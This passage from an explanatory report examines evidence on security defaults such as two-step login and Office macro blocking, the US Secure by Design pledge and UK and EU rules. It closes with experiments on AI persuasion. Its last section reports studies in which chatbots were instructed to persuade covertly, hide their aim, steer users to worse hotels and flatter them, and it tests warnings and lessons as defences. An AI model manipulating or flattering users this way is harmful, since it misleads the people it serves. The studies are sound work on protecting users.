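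What matters is the relative risk, which is the chance that attackers compromise an account with the protection divided by the chance for an account without it. If *s* is the share of hacked accounts that lacked the protection and *p* is the share of all accounts that had it, then

relative risk = ((1 − *s*) ÷ *p*) ÷ (*s* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

Suppose attackers hacked 1,000 of 100,000 accounts, and only one of the hacked accounts had two-step login. If 10% of all accounts had the protection, attackers got into one of 10,000 protected accounts and 999 of 90,000 unprotected ones. The relative risk is about 0.9%, so the protection was associated with a 99% reduction in risk. If only 1% had it, attackers got into one of 1,000 protected accounts and 999 of 99,000 unprotected ones. The relative risk is then about 10%, a 90% reduction.

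| Share of accounts with two-step login | Hacked, with it | Hacked, without it | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.010% | 1.11% | 0.9% |
| 9% | 0.011% | 1.10% | 1.0% |
| 1.8% | 0.056% | 1.02% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 0.100% | 1.01% | 9.9% |

The middle rows use Microsoft's own figures for how widely two-step login was used. The company later reported that use was 1.8% around 2019, while Weinert's "most optimistic" measure in January 2020 was about 9%. The 99.9% statistic is therefore compatible with a reduction in hacking risk of about 94% to 99%. That is still excellent protection, but if the reduction is about 94%, an account with two-step login is more than fifty times as likely to be hacked as "stops 99.9%" implies.

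Meyer and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, estimated the risk directly. Specialists examined by hand a sample of business accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. They confirmed 1,525 compromises among accounts with two-step login and 15,195 among accounts without it. Many compromises never reach a reviewer, so the team used random samples of accounts to estimate what share the specialists had caught, then scaled up the counts. They estimated that 59,414 accounts with two-step login were compromised, or 0.0079% of all accounts with it, compared with about 7.1 million accounts without it, or 1.0071%. The risk with two-step login was therefore 0.78% of the risk without it, a reduction of 99.22%.

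This estimate depends heavily on the scaling. The confirmed counts differ by a factor of ten and the scaled ones by a factor of about 120, because the team multiplied the protected count by 39 and the unprotected count by 466. The totals also imply that about half of all accounts had two-step login in 2022, whereas Microsoft put use at 37% a year later. The two figures may measure different things, since some owners set up a second step but rarely use it. If 37% were the right share and the number of compromises were correct, the reduction would still be about 98.6%. A bigger worry is that organisations that turn on two-step login probably take other precautions as well, and the study attributes the effects of those precautions to the second step.

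This worry mostly doesn't apply to another part of the study. The team found 7,861 accounts with leaked passwords and two-step login that attackers had tried to enter with the correct password. The second step kept the attackers out of 98.6% of them. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases and Microsoft's own app in just under 1%. Since the attackers already had the password, users' general care with passwords cannot explain the result.

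A protection can achieve a reduction of 98% or 99% for a protected account but a reduction of 50% or 80% after a company switches it on for everyone, because some people opt out, some already had partial protection, and some attacks never involve a login. The smaller figures are closer to what a company can expect to gain from changing the default, although researchers measured the larger ones more carefully.

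### Blocking macros in Office

Microsoft also made a big change to its default for macros, which are small programs inside Word or Excel files that automate repetitive tasks, such as reformatting a monthly sales report. For years, attackers emailed documents whose macros installed malicious software. Office showed a warning and ran the macros only if the user clicked a button marked "Enable content". The protection depended on the user's judgement, and attackers filled their documents with reasons to click.

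Windows attaches a hidden label, called the Mark of the Web, to files that arrive from the internet, including email attachments. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, when someone opens a labelled file that contains macros, Office first checks whether the file is in a folder the organisation trusts, whether a trusted publisher has signed the macro, whether an administrator has set a rule, and whether the user has approved the same file before. If none of these applies, Office blocks the macro and shows a banner with a link to an explanation, in place of the earlier button for running the macro. Users who still want to run it have to close the file, open its properties and tick a box marked "Unblock". Before the new default, administrators could block such macros, but they had to opt in.

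Microsoft announced the macro block in February 2022 and began testing it in a preview version of Office in April. In early July it withdrew the block without a proper announcement. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft's stated aim was to "enhance usability", and Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* adds that the company cited negative feedback from users. Security experts protested. Microsoft resumed the rollout later that month with clearer instructions. The block reached the main version of Office from 27 July, and organisations on slower update schedules in October 2022 and January 2023.

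The most quoted evidence of success comes from *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, a report by the email security company Proofpoint. The report found that the use of macros in the malicious email campaigns Proofpoint had analysed fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. The count ended before the main rollout began, so the block itself had protected few people by then. A similar default for an older type of Excel macro had come in earlier and may explain part of the decline, but Computer Weekly reports that campaigns with the newer type also fell, from just under 70 a month to just over 21. Sherrod DeGrippo of Proofpoint told the magazine that attackers had started looking for ways round the block as soon as Microsoft announced it.

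Proofpoint also counted what attackers sent, not how many computers they infected, and a single group can change these counts a lot. For example, use of the older Excel macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually active that month.

In 2023, after the rollout, IBM's security researchers found 93% fewer malicious emails with macros than in the year before, and almost none after March. The default probably ended macros as a common method of attack by email. Whether it reduced infections depends on what the attackers did next.

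### Where the attacks went

Displacement is harm that moves to another route after one is closed. Proofpoint saw this while macro use was still declining. Campaigns that used Windows shortcut files, which can launch a program when opened, rose by 1,675% between October 2021 and June 2022. The percentage is large because the starting number was small. Computer Weekly reports fewer than ten campaigns in October and just over 70 in June, which would fit a rise from 4 to 71.

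Attackers also packed their files inside archives and disk images, which are single files that hold other files. Windows labelled the outer file as coming from the internet, but the label often did not carry over to the contents. Campaigns that used such containers or shortcut files rose from about 70 to nearly 200 a month. That increase was more than twice the fall in campaigns with the newer macros, although the counts overlap because one campaign can use several kinds of file. NCSC Ireland (2022), the country's cybersecurity agency, warned in June that criminals were changing their methods because of the macro policy.

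Findings from Sophos, another security company, were less clear. In *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images as macro usage dwindles?*, Wixey reported fewer malicious Office files between April and September 2022 and more disk images, which peaked in July. Common archives such as ZIP files hardly changed apart from a spike in September, and rarer types rose until June and then fluctuated. Wixey wrote that it was hard to say whether archives were making up for the decline in macros.

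Several of the replacements did not last. IBM found that disk images had shrunk to a few percent of malicious containers by 2023, probably because filters began catching them and few people have a legitimate reason to email one. Attackers then sent large numbers of files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, for about three months. Microsoft blocked the dangerous kinds of embedded file that April, and IBM saw very little of the method after March. Proofpoint's follow-up on the same period described attackers constantly experimenting, with no single technique that worked reliably for all of them.

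Attackers eventually settled on methods that are hard to block. IBM saw them put malicious links in emails or in PDF attachments, which companies cannot ban because honest senders use them all the time. ITPro's *Malicious URLs overtake email attachments as the biggest malware threat* reports, from Proofpoint's data, that links have since become more common than attachments. Attackers also made more use of an old Office flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2017, which they can exploit only on computers without the fix. A newer trick called ClickFix persuades people to copy malicious code and run it themselves, so attackers again rely on a user's mistake, as they did with the old "Enable content" button.

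None of these companies published infection rates, so nobody can say how much of the harm disappeared and how much moved to other methods of attack. There is some reason to think that part of it disappeared. Attackers had used macros for years because they worked well, and the replacements were often more cumbersome. In one series of attacks that Sophos investigated, the victim had to follow an emailed link, download a disk image and open a shortcut inside it, which ran a script that loaded the malicious program. A victim can lose interest at any of the early steps, and security software may be able to block the attack at any of the later ones. But the fall in successful attacks could be much smaller than the 66% or 93% fall in macro attacks.

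Attackers adapted to two-step login as well. Some steal the token that a browser stores after a successful login, which lets them skip both steps. Others set up a fake page that passes the user's password and code to the real site as the user types them. Some persuade users to give a malicious app access to their account, and that access can survive a password change.

These newer methods still make up a small share of attempts. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) found that more than 97% of attacks on accounts between April and June 2025 were attempts to guess passwords. Token theft accounted for about 2.4% and fake relay pages for 0.24%. The report also says that modern two-step login still cuts the risk of compromise by more than 99%. However, the shares of attacks include failed attempts. Millions of password guesses can fail, while one stolen token may be enough to open a mailbox,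 so token theft could cause far more than 2.4% of break-ins.

The usual answer is a stronger second step. With a security key or a passkey (a login credential stored on the user's device), the proof works only on the genuine site, so a fake page collects nothing useful. The next edition of the report (Microsoft, 2026) counts such phishing-resistant methods among the best safeguards and also lists people as a heavily exploited way in. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) states that phishing-resistant login now protects 99.97% of user and device pairs inside the company. That figure measures adoption at Microsoft and not how many compromises the method prevented.

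### What the defaults cost

A second login step gives people another way to lock themselves out. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) points out that the backup method may be on the same device as the main one, so a person who loses a phone can lose both. But if recovery is easy, an attacker can use it too.

In *Quantifying costs of enhanced security in multifactor authentication* (2025), Hastings, Moore and colleagues measured some of the everyday inconvenience of stricter two-step login by comparing a university's login records from before and after a 2022 change. Users of the login app, who had previously tapped "approve" on their phones, now had to type in a two-digit number from the login screen, which makes it harder to approve an attacker's request by accident. The share of app logins that failed rose from 10.2% to 17.9%. After a failure,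 the average time before the next attempt rose from 35 minutes to 81.

The new rule probably did not cause all of that increase. Failures among people who used text messages also rose, from 2.6% to 4.8%, although nothing had changed for them. Subtracting that rise leaves about 5.5 extra failures per hundred app logins. The time between attempts is also a rough measure of lost work, since some people will have taken a break. The study compares a strict second step with an easier one, so it does not show how much trouble two-step login causes compared with a password alone. Anyone choosing a default faces a trade-off, because text messages caused fewer failed logins at the university but let in more attackers in the study by Meyer and colleagues.

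Microsoft had better results with consumer accounts. The share of people who could recover a forgotten password without help rose from 16% to more than 90%, because the company now had a phone number or second address for them. Microsoft also reports that more customers stayed. These are before-and-after figures from a company defending its own decision, but they are evidence against the fear that a compulsory second step drives people away.

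A default causes more disruption when more honest users need what it blocks. One of Microsoft's newer policies closes a login route designed for devices without a keyboard, such as smart TVs. According to Microsoft, attackers use that route often and customers rarely do, so closing it inconveniences few people. Macros were harder to block because many offices rely on them. Microsoft's instructions to administrators list workarounds for shared folders, templates, add-ins and files on its cloud storage, and each one weakens the protection a little. For example, a finance department that gets spreadsheets with macros every month can ask its administrator to trust the folder where they arrive, but anyone who can save a file in that folder can then get a macro past the block.

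## The US campaign to make software manufacturers responsible for security

Google and Microsoft changed their defaults by choice. In March 2023, the US government set out to make the rest of the software industry take on more of the work of security too. The Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) stated that "end users bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks". Individuals, small businesses and local governments have little time or money for security, and the administration argued that one person's careless click should not be able to endanger the country.

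It also thought companies would not fix this unprompted, because software makers can use their market position to disclaim all liability in their contracts. A company that ships a product with a known flaw or an unsafe setting therefore saves money, while its customers pay for the break-ins. The administration proposed to shift liability onto companies that fail to take reasonable precautions. Since no company can prevent every flaw, it also wanted a "safe harbor" to shield those that follow recognised security practices.

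This is close to Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider, but the administration wanted to hold responsible those "most capable of taking action", who may not be the ones who can act at the lowest cost. For example, a manufacturer may be the only party that can remove a flaw but still need years to do it. The strategy's chapter on market forces contains no estimate of how many break-ins shifting responsibility would prevent or what it would cost.

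Making manufacturers liable required a new law, and none had passed when Biden left office. In the meantime, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure, tried to persuade manufacturers. In April 2023, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and seven agencies from six other countries published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, a set of principles that urged manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about flaws, and make senior executives accountable for both.

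The agencies defined a product as secure by default if it resists common attacks "out of the box without additional charge", and compared its protections to the seatbelts in every new car. Customers could still switch a protection off, but the product should make them "acutely aware" that doing so raises their risk. The agencies also wanted executives to see measurements of how well this approach worked for customers. Their examples included fewer urgent updates, fewer configuration errors and fewer openings for attackers, but not fewer compromises.

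### The seven goals of the pledge

In May 2024 CISA turned the principles into a voluntary pledge for makers of business software. The 68 signers at its announcement included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google and Microsoft. Signers agreed to make a good-faith effort over one year to work towards seven goals. The table lists the goals with examples of the evidence that CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* suggests companies could publish.

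| Goal | What signers agreed to work towards | Examples of acceptable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step login | Steps to increase its use measurably | Figures on use, or a blog post on where it is now the default |
| Default passwords | Measurable progress in reducing them | The number of products that still have one, or a blog post |
| Classes of flaw | Steps towards a significant fall in at least one common type | A blog post or a roadmap |
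| Security updates | Steps to get more customers to install them | The share of customers on each version, or a blog post |
| Disclosure policy | A promise not to sue outsiders who test products in good faith | The published policy |
| Flaw records | Prompt and complete public records of serious flaws | The cause of the flaw in every record |
| Evidence of intrusions | Better means for customers to detect a break-in | A policy on keeping activity logs, or a roadmap for adding them |

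A default password here is one that every unit of a product shares. Anyone who finds it in the manual can log in to any unit whose owner never changed it. A class of flaw is a type of programming mistake that recurs in many products. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a form on a website, and the site runs the command instead of storing it as text. Programmers can prevent this with a standard technique that keeps text and commands apart, so a company that always uses it gets rid of the whole class.

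The goals are sensible, but signers had a lot of freedom in how to meet them. For two-step login and security updates, a company could show progress with a change in customers' behaviour or just a change to the product. It could start with a few products and publish a plan for the others. A company that made no measurable progress was only encouraged to tell CISA why. The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA neither enforces it nor checks whether signers keep it.

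According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's original version had firmer commitments, but industry executives pushed back because they feared the agency was regulating software indirectly. CISA might not have attracted so many signers without softening the commitments.

### Features shipped and compromises prevented

CISA's director, Jen Easterly, reported more than 250 signers in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, and Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reported around 300 by April 2025.

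The reports they published mainly described features. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* lists posts from Amazon Web Services on adding passkeys and requiring two-step login for more accounts. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, posted about updating the kernel, the core of an operating system, more quickly. These changes are useful, but customers cannot tell from the posts whether attackers now get in less often. CISA adds that being listed does not guarantee that a company's products are secure.

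Nobody seems to have measured whether signers' customers suffered fewer compromises after the pledge. None of the seven goals required such a count. In describing the programme's achievements, Easterly gave the number of signers and praised Google's and Microsoft's efforts, but included no figures on compromises. Both companies reported large falls in hacked accounts after changing their login defaults, but they had made those changes before the pledge existed.

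CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited is the closest thing to public data on the pledge's results. SecurityWeek reports that the agency added 187 flaws in 2023, 185 in 2024 and 245 in 2025, a rise of about a third in the pledge's first full calendar year. This rise doesn't show that the pledge failed, because the list covers every company's products, including those of companies that didn't sign, and 94 of the flaws added in 2025 were already known before that year. The list also counts a flaw once whether attackers used it against one customer or ten thousand. Counts of all published flaws are even less informative, because the pledge asks companies to report more of them, and CISA warned that a company making real progress might see its count rise for a while.

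In August 2026 CISA published a review of the flaws from its 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries on the exploited list belonged to types of mistake that had ranked among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. The article concludes that voluntary pledges have "underdelivered". That may be right, but the review is better evidence that the problem persists than that the campaign had no effect on it. The period it covers began seven months before the pledge, and it has no comparison with what would have happened without one. Some of the remedies are also slow, since removing errors in how programs handle memory can mean rewriting large amounts of old code.

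Testing the pledge fairly would have been difficult even with good data. Companies that volunteer for a security pledge probably already take security more seriously than others, so a simple comparison of signers with non-signers would overstate the pledge's effect. But signers could at least have published the share of customer accounts that attackers compromised each year, both with and without each new protection. Microsoft's researchers had already estimated such figures for two-step login from the company's own records.

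### The programme after 2025

The campaign depended heavily on a few people. Jack Cable, one of its three senior advisers, left CISA in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. The other two, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced in April that they were accepting the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer. Cybersecurity Dive reported that experts had been predicting the campaign's end since the election. In March, the software trade group BSA had asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it did not name the campaign. CISA's acting director said the agency remained committed to the campaign's principles but its approach would "evolve".

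Lord and Zabierek continued their work outside government. MeriTalk's *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST* describes their move that summer to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November, in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, that they had founded their own group.

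CISA still gives manufacturers the same advice, but it has fewer people to promote it. Its workforce has been cut by nearly 40%, according to a commentary in The Cipher Brief (2026), and in October 2026 Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, described the agency as still recovering. In its August review, CISA acknowledged that consumers and small businesses still carry a disproportionate share of the burden, as the administration had complained in 2023.

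### Manufacturers in the 2026 strategy

On 6 March 2026 the Trump administration replaced the 2023 strategy with the much shorter *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, 2026). It has six "pillars": acting against adversaries, lighter regulation, government networks, critical infrastructure, new technologies and the workforce. Under the first, the administration promises "defensive and offensive cyber operations" and incentives for private companies to identify and disrupt attackers' networks.

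The text places no duty on software manufacturers. It never mentions secure defaults, and its few references to vendors concern critical infrastructure supply chains and moving away from products made by adversaries. The closest it comes to the earlier policy is a general promise to "build secure technologies and supply chains that protect user privacy from design to deployment", but it names no company as responsible for doing so.

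The strategy mentions liability once, in a sentence that promises to simplify cyber regulations to reduce the burden on companies, to "address liability", and to bring regulators and industry closer together. It does not explain what "address" means. The phrase could cover the 2023 plan to hold careless manufacturers liable, but in a sentence about reducing burdens it more naturally suggests protecting companies from lawsuits. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) finds no discussion of new regulations or increased liabilities for US companies. It also notes that the administration had already reversed an effort to impose stricter security requirements on companies that sell software to the government.

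Like the 2023 strategy, the 2026 strategy holds that citizens should not have to face sophisticated attackers alone, although it adds that "every American should take practical steps to protect themselves". Under the 2023 strategy, manufacturers would have helped by making products harder to attack, while the 2026 strategy relies more on the government and its private partners to stop attackers before they get in. A successful operation against a criminal group protects everyone that group would have attacked, but other groups can still exploit the same software flaws.

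Security Boulevard's *The White House Got the Cyber Strategy Right* (2026) defends the lighter approach, arguing that cybersecurity changes faster than any other field, which favours private companies over prescriptive rules. It calls the instinct behind developer liability "understandable" but its execution "problematic". The argument about speed is stronger against long checklists than against a ban on shared passwords, which would have been good advice twenty years ago. Lawfare accepts that federal rules overlap in confusing ways, as a Government Accountability Office report had just found, but warns that the administration's motive may be "simply less regulation". The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026), written a few days after the strategy was published, noted that the strategy came without the promised action plan, which made its practical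 effect hard to judge. Neither the strategy nor its predecessor estimates how many compromises its approach would prevent.

### Binding rules in the UK and the EU

Britain made one of the pledge's goals compulsory. Since 29 April 2024, nine days before CISA announced its pledge, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations have banned companies from selling internet-connected consumer devices, such as smart doorbells, baby monitors and home routers, with a universal default password. Each unit must have its own password, or the owner must set one. Manufacturers must also tell buyers how to report a flaw and how long the product will get security updates. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

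An inspector can check the password rule by buying two units of a product and comparing their passwords, whereas people can disagree about what counts as "measurable progress" towards fewer default passwords. There seems to be no published count of hacked devices before and after the ban to help show whether it has reduced break-ins. Such a count would need careful interpretation, because devices sold before the ban can stay in use for many years, which would delay the benefit, and attackers who can no longer use a shared password may turn to unpatched flaws.

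The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. It covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, and requires manufacturers to sell products with a secure default configuration. The main exception is for products tailor-made for a business customer, where the two sides can agree otherwise. The Act entered into force in December 2024, but this duty applies only from 11 December 2027, so there is no effect to measure yet. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. (The EU has dealt with compensation for defective software separately, in its Product Liability Directive.)

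Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to tell the authorities when attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in a product or when a severe incident affects its security, as the industry group SAFECode explains in *CRA Reporting Begins 11 September 2026* (2026). Regulators will have about 15 months of reports from before the secure-by-default duty begins, which gives them a baseline that the American campaign never had. However, the reports will not show how many customers attackers compromised, and companies may get better at noticing attacks as they get used to reporting them.

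### Promises without a measure of success

CISA had good reasons not to wait for perfect evidence. The evidence for two-step login was strong before the pledge, and no trial was needed to show that a password printed in a public manual is unsafe. A voluntary programme could also start within months, while the main duties of the EU's law take effect three years after its adoption. The weakness was that CISA asked for public promises without asking for the figures that would show whether customers were safer. When the new administration arrived, the programme had hundreds of signatures, but neither its supporters nor its critics had figures to show whether it had reduced compromises.

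The same problem came up again in August 2026, when more than 200 companies signed a letter on improving cyber defences in the age of AI. A CyberScoop commentary, *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), points out that the letter contains no binding targets and urges large customers to ask their suppliers for figures, including how quickly they contain an attack and whether their fixes work. Most small businesses and individuals, whom the 2023 strategy was most meant to relieve, can't insist on answers before signing a contract the way big companies can.

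Easterly compared the campaign to the movement for safer cars in the 1960s, when reformers persuaded the public that many deaths came from bad design and not just bad driving. The comparison is apt, but progress is harder to measure in software security. Governments counted road deaths every year, so people could see whether roads became safer as seat belts spread. Companies often don't know that an attacker has broken in, and have reasons to keep quiet when they do.

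## Warning and teaching people about AI persuasion

Persuasion is easier to measure than break-ins because researchers can ask people for their opinion, have them talk to an AI model, and then ask again. Several teams have done this in the past year, and some have also tested whether a warning or a lesson makes people harder to persuade.

### How much AI changes people's minds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with amateur and expert human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, exchanged text messages about it with a model or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, ordinary people recruited online shifted opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3, and AI models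 by about 13. The debaters, four of them world champions, had picked the issues and done about eight hours of paid preparation.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The models' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers held a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accuracy mattered less than quantity. Participants' sense that a partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of claims that were false, so users who try to resist by spotting errors will often fail. The effect faded from 12.9 points straight after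 the conversation to 1.9 points among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later.

All these participants had agreed to discuss a political issue, which people seldom do with a chatbot unprompted. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion in something closer to ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot, had people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

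Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while one open conversation changed it by 21 points. A more sensitive index of three questions detected a covert effect about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income and did so in about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten participants never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Velez and colleagues estimate that participants who did see one changed their views only about a fifth as much as those in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company could instruct its chatbot to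 be bolder, but users and outside auditors would then notice the bias more easily.

This is reassuring about secret political campaigns by chatbot, but less reassuring about personal advice, because someone who asks an assistant about a quarrel or an illness has already raised the subject and wants to discuss it at length.

### A short warning before the conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans that provide the strongest evidence so far for a user-side measure. Just before talking to an AI model, some participants read a short general warning that such models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may select information to favour one side. A control group saw no warning. Everyone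 then had at least three exchanges with a model instructed to change their view, usually by arguing against the position they had just given.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political topics with xAI's Grok 4.5. Some of them also learned which side the model would take, but this more specific warning worked no better than the general one.

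Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). General trust in AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance.

That is a large effect for a warning that takes perhaps twenty seconds to read. By comparison, eight months of phishing lessons at the San Diego hospital prevented about an eighth of failures. Orchinik and Rand also chose their main analyses in advance and reported every such study they had run. The warning's effect did not differ significantly between topics or between factual and emotional appeals.

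The size of the benefit depends on how it is calculated. Warnings reduced the shift in opinion by 2.1 points on the 100-point scale. The average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, so by this measure the reduction was closer to a quarter than a half. The two methods average the topics differently, and the models' persuasiveness varied so much that the 8.4-point average has a confidence interval from 0.5 to 16.3. People who have just read that AI can manipulate them may also be reluctant to admit that it changed their mind. The first experiment partly guarded against this by including a decision about which of two charities should get $100.

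*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a British experiment with similar results. In it, 1,500 adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot raised support by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label, and by practically the same amount, 13.1 points, with a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points.

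The plain label probably failed because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. Three in ten of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one. Yet since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The rule may still help where people could mistake a bot for a human, but it is unlikely to protect those who chose to open a chatbot.

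Disclosing the chatbot's aim works better, but it relies on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot. A campaign could hide its purpose by publishing a harmless description, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. The general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, because it is true of any model, whatever its aim.

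### Lessons and inoculation

A longer lesson might give people an understanding they can apply anywhere. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge et al., 2026) presents a game of about 15 minutes in which players act as a language model in training. They first predict the next word in a text, as a model does when it learns from huge amounts of writing. Then they answer questions by imitating good examples, and finally they choose between acceptable answers based on which would earn the higher reward. Some exercises show how a model can use emotional appeals or personal details to persuade.

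The researchers randomly assigned 274 people to play the game or watch a video on the history of AI. Each person then interacted with one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money out of them by any means, and the third steered them towards "featured" hotels. No real money changed hands.

The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower among those who had played the game, which is a smaller effect than a 42% drop in the number of people persuaded. In the group that watched the video, the agent with no good cause got money from 32% of people, and a 42% cut in the odds would bring that down to about 22%. The result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and the data are consistent with a reduction in the odds of anywhere from 4% to 65%, so the study needs to be repeated with more people.

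The game also raised players' scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, in which they rated their own knowledge and skills. But people with higher scores were no harder to persuade, and the gain in literacy did not explain the game's effect. The game may have worked mainly as a long warning, by reminding players, shortly before a model tried to manipulate them, that models can do this. In a Swiss phishing trial, a reminder alone also seemed to work as well as a lesson. If so, schools and employers that judge their teaching by literacy scores will not be measuring whether it protects people from manipulation.

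Inoculation is a more specific kind of lesson, in which a teacher shows people a weakened example of a misleading argument or technique. This makes them realise that they are vulnerable and lets them practise an answer. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist William McGuire, who argued in 1961 that people can build resistance to persuasion much as they build resistance to disease after a vaccine. Researchers have used inoculation widely against misinformation. In one field experiment, 90-second videos shown as YouTube advertisements to about 5.4 million users made viewers better at identifying manipulative content.

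Komissarov proposes doing the same for flattery and false authority in AI assistants, by letting students be fooled in low-stakes exercises. He expects students to move from enthusiasm through disappointment to more careful trust. His own courses seem to follow this pattern, but he observed it only informally as a teacher, and he says the idea has not been tested for AI.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at ten fixed points. For example, it praised their taste or promoted a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than the alternative. Two groups read a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write a manipulative message, as in inoculation games. For two other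 groups, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when a separate AI model detected a tactic. One of these groups also had to write a reply to the dog before the conversation could continue.

People with no help went along with the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. The dog that only barked reduced this to 53.7%. Neither of the briefings reduced it significantly, nor did the dog that demanded a reply. With about 30 people in each group, a moderate benefit from the briefings could easily have gone undetected. Still, people may stop thinking about a warning given at the start as they get on with the task, and this chatbot mixed its manipulation with ordinary help over 28 turns, far more than the minimum of three exchanges in Orchinik and Rand's experiments.

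The barking dog also changed what people did without making them noticeably better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged one that was. Participants flagged only 4% of the flattering messages, and they went along with flattery more often than any other tactic, 77% of the time. The YouTube videos improved people's ability to identify manipulation, but that may be weak evidence that they would have resisted it.

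### Warnings about flattery

Warnings also have their weakest record against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw no banner above the chat. Others saw a permanent banner stating that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

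The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot a little less, rate it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But people who saw them were about as convinced that they were in the right, and about as unwilling to apologise or make amends, as people who saw no banner. Any reduction in people's belief that they were in the right would be small, though the data can't quite rule out one of 0.15 standard deviations, which the study had set as the smallest effect worth caring about.

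This experiment is the closest to the case of the woman who quarrelled with her brother, and it suggests that a banner would not have stopped her from sending the message. She might have thought less of the assistant but still believed what it told her about herself. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, which the warnings did not change. They also suggest that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

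Whether a warning works may depend less on whether the subject is political or personal than on whether the model argues against people's views or flatters them. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite research by Marvel and Ju in which labels failed to stop flattering models from making people overconfident in political discussions. In the experiments by Orchinik and Rand, the model usually argued against people's views, so the warning gave them a reason to keep an opinion they already held. To heed a warning about flattery, people have to doubt an opinion they like. No experiment has directly compared warnings in these two situations.

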